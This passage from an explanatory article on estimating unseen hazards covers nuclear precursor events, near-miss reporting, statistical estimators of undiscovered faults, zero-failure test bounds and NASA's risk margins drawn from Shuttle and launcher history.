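Suppose the camera first recognises the man with the painting from 12 m away, and he jumps back before he is hit. This changes the first indicator but not the accident statistics, because nobody was hurt. If similar cases push the indicator over its limit, the developer knows that a claim in the safety case is false before anyone has been hit.

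But if the camera never recognises him, there is no distance to record and the indicator looks fine. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) propose catching such problems with "meta-SPIs", which measure whether the indicators themselves perform as expected. The shuttle's developer could have staff watch a random sample of recordings and count the people the camera missed.

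Ratiu and colleagues also complain that the many published examples of indicators often don't make clear how each one contributes to safety. Their proposal is early work and does not show how many hazards such indicators catch. An indicator tied to a claim also cannot reveal a hazard that no claim covers, such as a passenger's coat caught in the door. A cruder count, such as the number of unexplained emergency stops, would catch some of these hazards.

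### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

A *precursor* is an event that follows part of the path to an accident and then stops. The best-known example happened on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a new nuclear plant in Ohio.

In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. A tank called the pressurizer holds water with steam above it, and operators used its water level to judge how full the whole cooling system was. A relief valve at the top lets steam out when the pressure gets too high. If the valve sticks open, the level becomes misleading because it rises as water surges into the tank, even though the system is losing coolant.

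At Davis-Besse, a false signal reduced the supply of water to a steam generator, which removes heat from the reactor's cooling water. The pressure rose, and the relief valve opened repeatedly and then stuck open. According to an early US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) record, this happened because a relay was missing from the valve's control circuit. As the pressure fell and the water level rose, the operators cut back the emergency pumps, apparently because they trusted the level reading. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, a backup valve was closed, ending the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% power, and there were no serious consequences.

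The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the NRC both investigated the incident. One of the manufacturer's engineers wrote in an internal memo that if the reactor had been at full power, the core might well have been uncovered and the fuel damaged. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to repeat the mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, separately analysed how the level could rise while the pressure fell, and his analysis reached the manufacturer, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that nobody had passed these warnings on to the utilities.

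On 28 March 1979 the relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, which was running near full power. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, so the operators believed it was shut. They saw the level rise and reduced the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Coolant escaped for more than two hours, and part of the core overheated and collapsed. The Commission concluded that the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open if the operators had not reduced the emergency flow. Derivan, the shift supervisor from the Davis-Besse event, later defended them in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

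At least three organisations had documented the hazard, but it was still an unknown unknown to the operators in the control room at Three Mile Island. The Commission's findings suggest two reasons why the warning got lost. The NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid too little attention to small leaks, although a government risk study from the mid-1970s had shown that small leaks were much more likely and could do the same damage. There was also no reliable system for turning one plant's experience into instructions for others. A separate NRC inquiry concluded that both the industry and the regulator had to start evaluating operating experience systematically.

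### Scoring an event that did no harm

In 1978, before the accident, a review committee recommended that the NRC use probabilistic risk assessment to analyse precursors. The NRC set up the *Accident Sequence Precursor* programme in the summer of 1979 and published its first major report in 1982, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

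The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure. Plants have to report certain events, and a first screening removes about 85% of the reports. For the remaining events, analysts use simple checks or adjust a computer model of the plant to match what happened. They then calculate one of two figures:

- If something started a possible accident, such as a power cut, they calculate the *conditional core damage probability*. They set the probability of the power cut to 1, because it happened, and work out the chance that further failures would have led to core damage.
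- If safety equipment was out of order but nothing started an accident, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

An event generally counts as a precursor at 1 in a million, although the threshold is higher for some events that start an accident sequence. It is an "important" precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a "significant" one at 1 in 1,000.

On 10 August 2020, a windstorm with gusts estimated at close to 130 miles per hour hit the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. It damaged all six of the plant's connections to outside power, and the reactor shut down automatically. Two diesel generators powered the safety equipment for about 25 hours. While they ran, debris clogged a strainer in the cooling water supply for one of them, and operators bypassed the strainer. The core was not damaged, and inspectors found no violations that were more than minor.

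The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) nevertheless gave the event a conditional core damage probability of 8 × 10⁻⁴, meaning that if the same power cut struck the plant 1,250 times under the same conditions, the model would predict core damage about once. The largest share of that probability, about 35%, came from a sequence in which both diesels fail, both high-pressure systems for supplying water to the reactor fail, and nobody restores power within 30 minutes. The probability would have been about ten times higher without the plant's FLEX measures, which include portable pumps and generators for extreme events. Thaggard (2021), in *Transmittal of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2020 Annual Report*, noted that no event had reached a probability of 1 in 10,000 since 2012.

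This time the NRC shared the lesson with every US reactor operator, a year after the storm, in *Information Notice 2021-03* (2021). The notice listed features that reduce the risk, such as alarms for clogged strainers and other ways of cooling the diesels, but did not require operators to add them. NRC staff had also analysed eight other plants and found that none needed immediate action.

The scores help people compare events, but people would not necessarily have noticed the warning before Three Mile Island from its score alone. The NRC now gives the 1977 Davis-Besse event a score of 1 in 1,000, which makes it a significant precursor. Seven other events from 1977 also qualify, and four of them have higher scores. Davis-Besse was so valuable because its operators made a mistake that others could repeat, and somebody had to read the account as well as the score to see that.

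The scores also leave out anything missing from the models used to calculate them. Most of these models still omit fires and floods inside the plant, which analysts have to judge separately. But comparing a real event with the model can reveal an omission. At Duane Arnold, the analysts found that the model left out the operators' ability to bypass a clogged strainer, and added it. The missing item was a safeguard, but the same comparison could reveal a missing hazard.

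Counting precursors can also mislead, because a few events can account for most of the risk. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) records 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk.

### Whether near-miss reporting prevents accidents

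US nuclear plants must by law report certain events. Many other organisations rely on staff to report *near misses*, unplanned events that could have injured someone but did not. Supporters of this practice often cite a ratio that Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance investigator, published around 1930: for every major accident there are 29 minor ones and 300 near misses. The ratio may help persuade managers to take small events seriously, but it does not mean that preventing any 300 near misses prevents a disaster. For example, better handrails at a fuel depot reduce falls on the stairs but do not stop the gauge on a petrol tank from sticking.

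The evidence that reporting near misses reduces accidents is encouraging but limited. *Relationship Between Companies' Responses to Near-Miss Reports and Turnover Intentions of Workers* cites several studies in which analysing near misses and acting on them reduced serious workplace accidents. Its own survey measured whether workers wanted to leave their jobs, so it does not test this claim. Comparisons between companies are also hard to interpret, because a company that investigates near misses carefully is likely to be careful in other ways.

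The number of near-miss reports is a poor measure of success. As'ad (2026), in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, observes that when reports increase, hospital leaders cannot tell whether safety is getting worse or staff are reporting more of the near misses that occur. A fall is just as ambiguous, since staff may have fewer near misses to report or have given up reporting them.

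Under-reporting is common. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, surveyed 2,200 operating-room nurses in China. About 70% had seen a near miss in the previous 12 months, yet formal reporting in operating rooms remains limited. The figure depends on the nurses' memories and their own definitions of a near miss, but it suggests an organisation's records contain only part of what its staff have seen.

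Fear of blame is one reason people don't report incidents. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found that punishing people for reporting incidents was a major deterrent, along with heavy workloads and a lack of feedback. Blame also reduces what an organisation learns from the reports it does get. In one of the hospital divisions that *Incident reporting systems* examined, the nurse leaders who analysed incidents mostly focused on the individual involved. An investigation of that kind at Davis-Besse could have ended with a reprimand for the operators, leaving the next crew just as likely to be misled by the water level.

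Staff also stop reporting when their reports seem to have no effect. In *Understanding nurses' experiences with near-miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals*, nurses described sending detailed reports and never hearing what happened, while similar errors continued. This is one of the easier problems to fix, because a manager can tell the person who reported a near miss what the organisation did about it, or why it decided to do nothing.

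The most dangerous mistake is to treat a lucky outcome as proof of safety. NASA did this when space shuttles returned safely despite damaged seals and foam strikes, the same problems that later led to the loss of Challenger and Columbia. Even if a fault causes a serious accident one time in 20, there is about a 60% chance that its first ten occurrences will all be harmless.

Investigators can guard against this by asking what stopped the event and whether the same factor would be present next time. The Davis-Besse reactor was at low power and its leak ended after about 20 minutes, whereas the Three Mile Island reactor was near full power and its leak lasted more than two hours.

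## Estimating how much remains unseen

After a team has searched a design and watched the system run, it has to decide whether to keep looking for hazards. The results so far give some idea of how many remain. The team's list is probably close to complete if it keeps finding problems it has seen many times before, but not if most of the problems are new. Several formulas quantify this idea.

### Types that have appeared only once

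Suppose the driverless shuttle makes 2,000 unplanned stops in its first year, and the engineers sort them by cause. Most causes come up again and again, but 60 have come up exactly once and 20 exactly twice. The *Good-Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next stop will have a cause that is not yet on the list:

f₁ / n = 60 / 2,000 = 3%

Here f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of events. Of the 2,000 stops, 60 have a cause that appears in none of the other 1,999. Each of those 60 would have been new to someone who had seen all the others, so the next stop should have a new cause about 3% of the time.

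The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). It assumes nothing about how many causes exist or how common each one is, but the events must be independent and come from the same conditions throughout. Its estimates are slightly too high on average. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) puts this bias at less than 1/n, or 0.05 percentage points for the shuttle. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) offers an estimator with far less bias, but the bias is already negligible for the shuttle.

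Random scatter matters more. The worst-case error in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) implies that with 2,000 events the estimate could typically be off by as much as 1.8 percentage points. That error would be small if the true value were 30%, but large if it were 3%. The method is weakest when the true value is tiny. If no cause had come up exactly once, the estimate would be zero, even though a very rare cause could still exist.

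The result also depends on how finely the engineers sort the stops. They could enter a mattress, a ladder and a large painting as one common cause, "object in the road", or as three separate causes that may each have come up only once.

The statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound on the number of types that nobody has seen yet. It also uses f₂, the number of types seen exactly twice:

f₁² / (2f₂) = 60² / (2 × 20) = 90

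The formula would be exact, on average, if all causes were equally common. Suppose there are S causes and each comes up λ times a year on average. By the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events, the expected number of causes that don't come up in a year is Se^(−λ). The expected number that come up once is Sλe^(−λ), and the expected number that come up twice is Sλ²e^(−λ)/2. Squaring the second expression and dividing by twice the third gives the first. In practice some causes are much rarer than others, and the rare ones are the most likely to go unseen, so the true number of unseen causes is usually higher than the formula gives.

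For the shuttle, at least 90 unseen causes together have a 3% chance of causing the next stop, so the average unseen cause accounts for no more than one in 3,000 stops. Neither figure measures danger, because even if most of these causes are harmless, one might kill somebody.

### Trying the estimates on software

Software testers can check these formulas against very large samples by using a *fuzzer*, a program that feeds another program millions of randomly altered inputs to see whether any make it crash. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treated each input as an animal caught in a forest and each path an input takes through the code as a species. Böhme then tested the formulas by running a fuzzer called AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many web browsers use to read images.

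| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,100 |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Good-Turing chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Total number of paths, from Chao's formula | about 6,370 | about 5,200 |

Between 12 and 24 hours, the Good-Turing estimate fell to about a ninth of its earlier value. AFL normally displays the time since it last found a new path, which was 18 minutes at 12 hours and 31 seconds at 24 hours, so a tester who relied on it might have thought that discoveries were speeding up. Böhme suggests that a tester could reasonably stop at 24 hours, because the next new path would take about 15 minutes to find.

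No input crashed the program. Because a crash would count as a new path, the Good-Turing figure is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. This limit applies only to inputs that AFL can produce from its starting files and to memory errors that the test's crash detector recognises.

Chao's formula did less well. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the formula estimated a total of 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was therefore almost 1,000 too high, even though the formula is supposed to give a lower bound. The 24-hour estimate was below the number of paths the fuzzer went on to find.

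One likely reason is that AFL's pool of inputs changes as it runs. AFL keeps the inputs that reached new code and alters them further, so one discovery makes related discoveries more likely. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and note that the chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), earlier methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk in such campaigns.

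The same problem affects forecasts of progress. Ten minutes into a run, Böhme's method predicted that the fuzzer would have executed 71.7% of the program's statements by the fifteenth minute, but the actual figure was 83.3%. The first ten minutes of data contained no sign of this jump, although eight of the eleven forecasts were within one percentage point of the actual figure. Researchers have not settled how far to trust these estimators in fuzzing, and *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposed a study to test them.

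### Overlap between two reviewers

A design review produces dozens of findings rather than millions, but a team can still estimate what it missed by having two people search separately. Suppose one engineer finds 20 defects in the design of the shuttle's doors, another finds 25, and 10 defects are on both lists. The first engineer found 10 of the second's 25, or 40%. If this engineer finds 40% of all defects, the 20 on the first list are 40% of 50:

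N = (20 × 25) / 10 = 50

The two engineers found 35 different defects between them, so about 15 are still hidden. This method is called *capture-recapture*, after the way biologists count fish. They tag and release one catch, then count the tagged fish in the next.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every defect is equally easy to find. It also assumes that people can tell when two differently worded findings describe the same defect. The second assumption is almost never true. Suppose the doors really have 25 obvious defects, of which each reviewer finds 80%, and 100 subtle ones, of which each finds 10%. Each reviewer then finds about 20 obvious defects and 10 subtle ones. They share about 16 of the obvious defects and one of the subtle ones, so the estimate is:

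N = (30 × 30) / 17 ≈ 53

The reviewers have found 43 different defects and would conclude that about 10 remain, but 82 actually remain. Most of the defects they both found are easy to see, which makes their search look more thorough than it was. If neither reviewer knows, for example, how passengers in wheelchairs use the doors, defects that can be found only with that knowledge will not affect the estimate. The estimate of about 190 risks at the London warfarin service has this weakness because both teams worked from the same diagram.

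The opposite error occurs when reviewers divide the work. If one concentrates on the motor and the other on the software, their lists of defects hardly overlap and the estimate is too high. When both reviewers have examined the same parts of the system, a large estimate is good evidence that many defects remain, but a small estimate is poor evidence that few remain.

### What a record without failures can prove

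Even if a system has never failed, we can estimate an upper limit on its failure rate. If each trial independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, which gives the *rule of three*: after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence.

If the shuttle makes 3,000 trips without an injury, the 95% confidence bound on the injury rate is 1 in 1,000 trips. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that this confidence level means a system with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of such a record. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound.

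The rule is useful against unknown unknowns because it covers all causes of injury together, including those nobody has thought of, provided they could have occurred during the trials. The drawback is how many trials it takes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, worked out how far driverless cars would have to go to match American drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

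n ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

This distance assumes that no one dies during the test. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Less severe harm is easier to measure because it is more common, and Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough to check injury and crash rates. Larger fleets cover these distances sooner, but the miles count as a single test only if the cars remain essentially the same.

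For software that controls an aircraft in flight, the requirement can be far stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. By the rule of three, those 10,000 copies would have to run without failure for about 340 years to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is that low.

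Butler and Finelli examined whether fixing each bug as it appears and projecting the improvement forward could shorten this. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed its first few bugs. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 bugs removed to reach the target. Finding the last of these alone would take about 340,000 years of testing, because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before.

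One exception is a system that receives only one input a day. Butler and Finelli calculated that if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that the levels of reliability people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". So a claim that software will fail less than once in a billion hours must rest mainly on an argument about its design, and that argument could be wrong.

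### Doubt about the argument itself

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe how to allow for that possibility. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The probability that matters to the public is:

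P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where an arithmetic mistake can kill a patient, 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error.

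An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The safety report for the Buncefield oil depot modelled a large pool fire as the worst credible accident, so it would have missed the explosion even if all its calculations were correct. If the theory, the model and the calculations each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about three in a thousand.

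If an argument puts a risk at 30%, a flaw in it could mean that the true risk is either lower or higher. If it puts the risk at one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be far higher. No argument can remove all doubt about itself, but a second one can reduce that doubt. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two arguments that use the same accident database or the same model of a fire give much less protection.

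P(X | not A) is the weak part of the method because it is usually a guess. If the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example falls from one in a million to two in a billion. The formula is therefore more useful for checking very low estimates than for calculating better ones. If a claimed risk is far smaller than the chance of a serious mistake in the analysis, the claim needs support from outside that analysis.

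### Assuming the worst that a belief allows

Engineers can use Bayesian statistics to combine this kind of doubt with test results. They start with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what they believe about the failure rate before testing, and update it as results arrive. But nobody can honestly specify the whole distribution. An engineer might be able to defend a statement like "I am 99% confident that this brake fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 uses", but have no idea how to spread the remaining 1% over higher failure rates.

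*Conservative Bayesian inference* starts from the partial statement. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes it, the method considers every prior that fits the statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result. For the brake, the worst case puts 99% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, and the remaining 1% on a brake that always fails:

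0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101

The brake's expected probability of failure is about 1 in 100, even though the engineer is 99% sure that the probability is only 1 in 10,000.

A little testing helps a lot here. One successful use rules out a brake that always fails, and after 100 successful uses the most pessimistic expected value drops to about 1.4 in 10,000, because a brake that failed often would almost certainly have failed by then. But no amount of testing can bring the result below 1 in 10,000, because the engineer's statement allows for a brake exactly that bad. To claim a lower figure, the engineer has to justify a stronger belief before testing, for example that there is some chance the brake's software contains no faults.

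*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that strong prior confidence could reduce the test mileage for a driverless vehicle to a feasible level. Much of the evidence for safety must then come from whatever justifies that confidence, such as the record of earlier versions or a thorough analysis of the design, rather than from test driving. If the people who state the prior are overconfident, the calculation will be too, even if it makes pessimistic assumptions about whatever the prior leaves unspecified.

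### Surprises that continue after each fix

Ten scenarios caused all the dangerous surprises in the shuttle's first town. The second town had 10,000 such scenarios, and fixing everything the test fleet met there removed only about 1% of the danger. In a similar example from *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), fixing every surprise from a billion miles of testing raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million to only 1.01 million miles.

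Both tests produced about 100 surprises, but the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise is new differs greatly between the towns. In the first town, each scenario has come up about ten times, so almost certainly none has come up just once, and the estimate is close to zero. In the second town, about 99 of the 100 surprises are one-offs, so the estimate is about 99%. Chao's bound is much less precise there because it depends on how many scenarios came up twice, which will probably be none or one. If one did, the formula gives about 4,800 unseen scenarios when there are really about 9,900. If none did, the formula cannot be used in this form.

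*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that with a distribution like the second town's, developers might never reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing the problems they find, and that vehicles will need a way to stay safe when they meet something new.

In a more recent article, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives reasons to expect this pattern on real roads. Many surprises are new combinations of familiar things. A car should stop at a fixed stop sign and then drive on, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round. A developer may have plenty of recordings of people, poles and stop signs but none of this situation.

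Fixes can also fail. Koopman cites a report that a school district tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, but that the effort failed. Because the world keeps changing, new kinds of surprises also appear while developers are still dealing with the old ones.

Rare surprises can also be the worst. Koopman compares them with a lottery. Someone who studied a million tickets would probably see no grand prize and might conclude that the game pays only small amounts. Similarly, a record of minor incidents may not include the accident that would kill the most people.

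### When the future differs from the sample

All the calculations based on counts or trials are valid only if future conditions resemble those sampled. If the factory's press completes 30,000 strokes without a failure of the light curtain, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1 in 10,000 strokes. But if all the sheets pressed were dull steel, that result holds for similar work but does not apply to the first polished sheet.

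Changes to the system cause the same difficulty as changes to its surroundings. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a mailing list discussion in which the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out that the RAND calculation assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same. Developers of driverless cars update their software regularly, so on a strict reading each update restarts the count.

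Researchers are looking for ways to keep some of the earlier evidence when a system changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that carry over evidence of safe operation from before the change, if engineers can support the assumption that the change was an improvement. It also describes a staged approach, in which a developer starts with a small deployment to limit the risk and uses the evidence of safe operation to justify later stages. When a new system has almost no record of its own, engineers can use the histories of similar systems to set a margin.

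An organisation can test for past changes by comparing an estimate from the earlier part of its record with what happened in the later part. Suppose the shuttle's first six months gave a 3% chance that the next stop would have a new cause, but 10% of the stops in the following weeks had new causes. Either conditions have changed or the engineers have started sorting the stops differently, and they should find out which before they use the estimate again. The test uses only existing data, so it can't detect the effects of future changes, such as next month's new route, which will take the shuttle past a school for the first time.

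## Safety margins for risks missing from the calculation

A new rocket has hardly any flights, so its engineers cannot use its record to estimate how much risk their calculations have missed. They can still keep a safety margin between the calculated risk and the limit, but they have to decide how large it should be. In the 2010s, a group working for NASA tried to work out the size by comparing the calculated risks of earlier systems with what later happened to them.

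### Margins on strength, mass and money

Engineers have long protected structures with a *factor of safety*, the load that would break a part divided by the largest load they expect it to carry. Suppose the sheet-metal factory lifts its steel with a hoist. If the chain would break at 5 tonnes and the heaviest stack weighs 1 tonne, the factor of safety is 5. The spare strength covers known uncertainties, such as a flaw in a link or a stack that somebody weighed wrongly. It also covers causes nobody has thought of, but only if they add load or weaken the chain, so it wouldn't protect a worker whose sleeve catches on the hook.

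A larger safety factor adds weight and expense. Aircraft designers, who must keep weight low, commonly use 1.5 and rely more heavily on testing and inspection.

Project managers hold back mass and money for similar reasons. The second volume of NASA's *System Safety Handbook* (2014) describes how engineers keep a spacecraft's calculated mass below what the rocket can lift, because designs tend to get heavier as they mature. Managers also add enough to a budget to be 70% confident of staying within it. Early estimates can still be far too low. According to figures collected by Benjamin and colleagues, the Space Shuttle programme cost 4.6 times its original estimate after adjusting for inflation. By 2013, the expected cost of the James Webb Space Telescope had reached 3.6 times the first estimate.

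NASA did not require a margin between a project's calculated accident risk and its limit, so a project with a limit of 1 in 100 could pass with a calculated risk of 1 in 101. In its report for 2014, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA, warned that the actual risk of the new SLS rocket and Orion capsule could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, especially on early flights. It called for a healthy margin between the calculated risk and the limit.

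### A margin on probability

Benjamin and colleagues divide the total risk of a new system into the known risk, which analysts calculate from their list of scenarios, and the risk from everything unknown or underappreciated. The *margin ratio*, r, is the unknown and underappreciated risk divided by the known risk, so:

total risk = known risk × (1 + r)

If the total has to stay within a limit, the calculated risk must satisfy:

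known risk ≤ limit / (1 + r)

The margin is a ratio rather than a fixed amount because measures against known hazards often also protect against unknown ones. For example, after the loss of the Shuttle Columbia, NASA began photographing each Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for damage from foam, and the photographs could also reveal damage from small meteoroids.

A narrow fix can shrink the safety margin without reducing the risks the margin is meant to cover. Suppose a rocket has a known risk of 1 in 500 and a margin ratio of 4, so its engineers allow 4 in 500 for what they have missed. If they replace one unreliable valve and the known risk falls to 1 in 5,000, the allowance falls to 4 in 5,000, although the new valve does not reduce the other hazards. An analyst who leaves out half the scenarios also gets a smaller margin, just when a larger one is needed. The method therefore has to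 start from an analysis that does not knowingly omit important sources of risk.

*The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) explains how the margin shrinks over the life of a programme as engineers gain experience with the system. NASA sets a *safety threshold*, the highest total risk it will tolerate on the first flights, and a stricter *safety goal* for the long term. When a flight reveals a new hazard, analysts add it to their list, so the known risk goes up and may exceed its limit until engineers deal with the problem. The organisation that builds the spacecraft has to show that the known risk is low enough, but the organisation above it has to justify the size of the margin, so that builders can't choose a margin that suits them.

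### Challenger and Columbia

Much of the evidence for the size of the margin comes from the Space Shuttle, which flew 135 times and had two accidents that each killed all seven astronauts aboard. On 28 January 1986, Challenger took off on the programme's 25th flight after a freezing night. A rubber O-ring seal failed in a joint of one of the solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas escaped and struck the external fuel tank. The tank ruptured, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell off Columbia's external tank during launch and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole and destroyed the wing.

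NASA knew of both hazards but underestimated them, partly because earlier flights had returned safely. Benjamin and colleagues also blame poorly validated models. For example, nobody had properly checked the model of foam damage to the wing against the full range of flight conditions.

Analysts had estimated the chance of losing a crew on a single flight several times, with very different results:

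| Year | Estimated risk per flight | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | More use of failure data |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | NASA's first in-house risk assessment, limited in scope |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar to 1995, unpublished |
| 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full risk assessments after Columbia |

In 2011 Teri Hamlin and colleagues used NASA's latest risk model, which included the lessons of both accidents, to estimate how dangerous each earlier shuttle flight had been. They estimated the risk of the first flight, in 1981, at about 1 in 12. One of the margin study's authors then recalculated this figure as if neither accident had happened. He gave booster failures and debris strikes the much lower probabilities that analysts assign to them today, and got 1 in 42.

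By this estimate, the total risk was about 3.5 times the known risk for the first flight, about five times just before the 25th flight (a margin ratio of 4), and about three times before the 87th.

The risk fell, rose and then fell again. In Hamlin's model, the redesign after Challenger cut the total by about 40%. In the late 1990s, NASA followed a directive to stop using Freon when applying the foam. Far more debris then hit the Shuttle, which raised the total risk by about 80%. There had been no warning of this in more than 80 flights with the old foam. The changes after Columbia cut the risk by about 35%.

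### Rockets and reactors

Rockets have failed often enough for analysts to count the failures directly. Benjamin and colleagues compiled the records of 19 launcher families up to 1999. Fifteen families had flown at least five times, and 21 of the 75 launches that made up the first five of each failed, or 28%. The failure rate over all launches by the 19 families was about 7%.

This comparison exaggerates the improvement of a typical family, because the families with the most launches count the most in the overall rate. The Russian Soyuz and Molniya rockets alone made 1,573 of the 3,665 launches. If each of the 15 families counts equally, their overall failure rates average about 12%, and early launches failed a little more than twice as often as that.

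*Reliability growth* is the improvement in a system's success rate as people use it and correct its faults. Benjamin and colleagues fitted curves to the early flights of Soyuz and Molniya, Atlas, Delta and the Shuttle, and all four fell at the same rate:

p(n) = p₀ × e^(−0.018n)

Here n is the number of flights so far and p₀ is the initial risk, which ranges from 0.13 for the Shuttle to 0.72 for Soyuz and Molniya. The risk halves every ln 2 / 0.018 ≈ 39 flights, so a rocket that starts with a 40% chance of failure would have about a 20% chance after 40 flights and 10% after 80. NASA assumes that the risk levels off after 100 to 150 flights.

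The study attributes the shared rate to each programme's policy of looking for the cause of every failure and then changing the rocket's design or operation. Flying more often does not reduce the risk without those changes. The curve also requires a fairly small number of causes to account for most early failures, so that each fix removes a noticeable share of the risk. In the driverless shuttle's second town, where 10,000 rare scenarios caused the danger, 40 fixes would make almost no difference.

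Other equipment has shown similar growth in reliability. In 1964 data on aircraft and power equipment, early failure rates were up to 12 times the mature rate. For US Army systems such as helicopters and missiles, they were up to six times the mature rate. Benjamin and colleagues assumed that better technology explained a factor of two, as it roughly did for the Shuttle's known risks. Dividing by two leaves a total risk of about six times the known risk for the aircraft and power equipment, and about three times for the Army systems.

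The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first modern, full-scale risk assessment of nuclear plants, predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for a combined 15,080 years and had three accidents with core melts, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 years, or four times the predicted rate. The first two happened within the first 4,000 years of operation, at ten times the predicted rate. Benjamin and colleagues therefore estimate that the total risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the prediction.

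### Choosing a ratio

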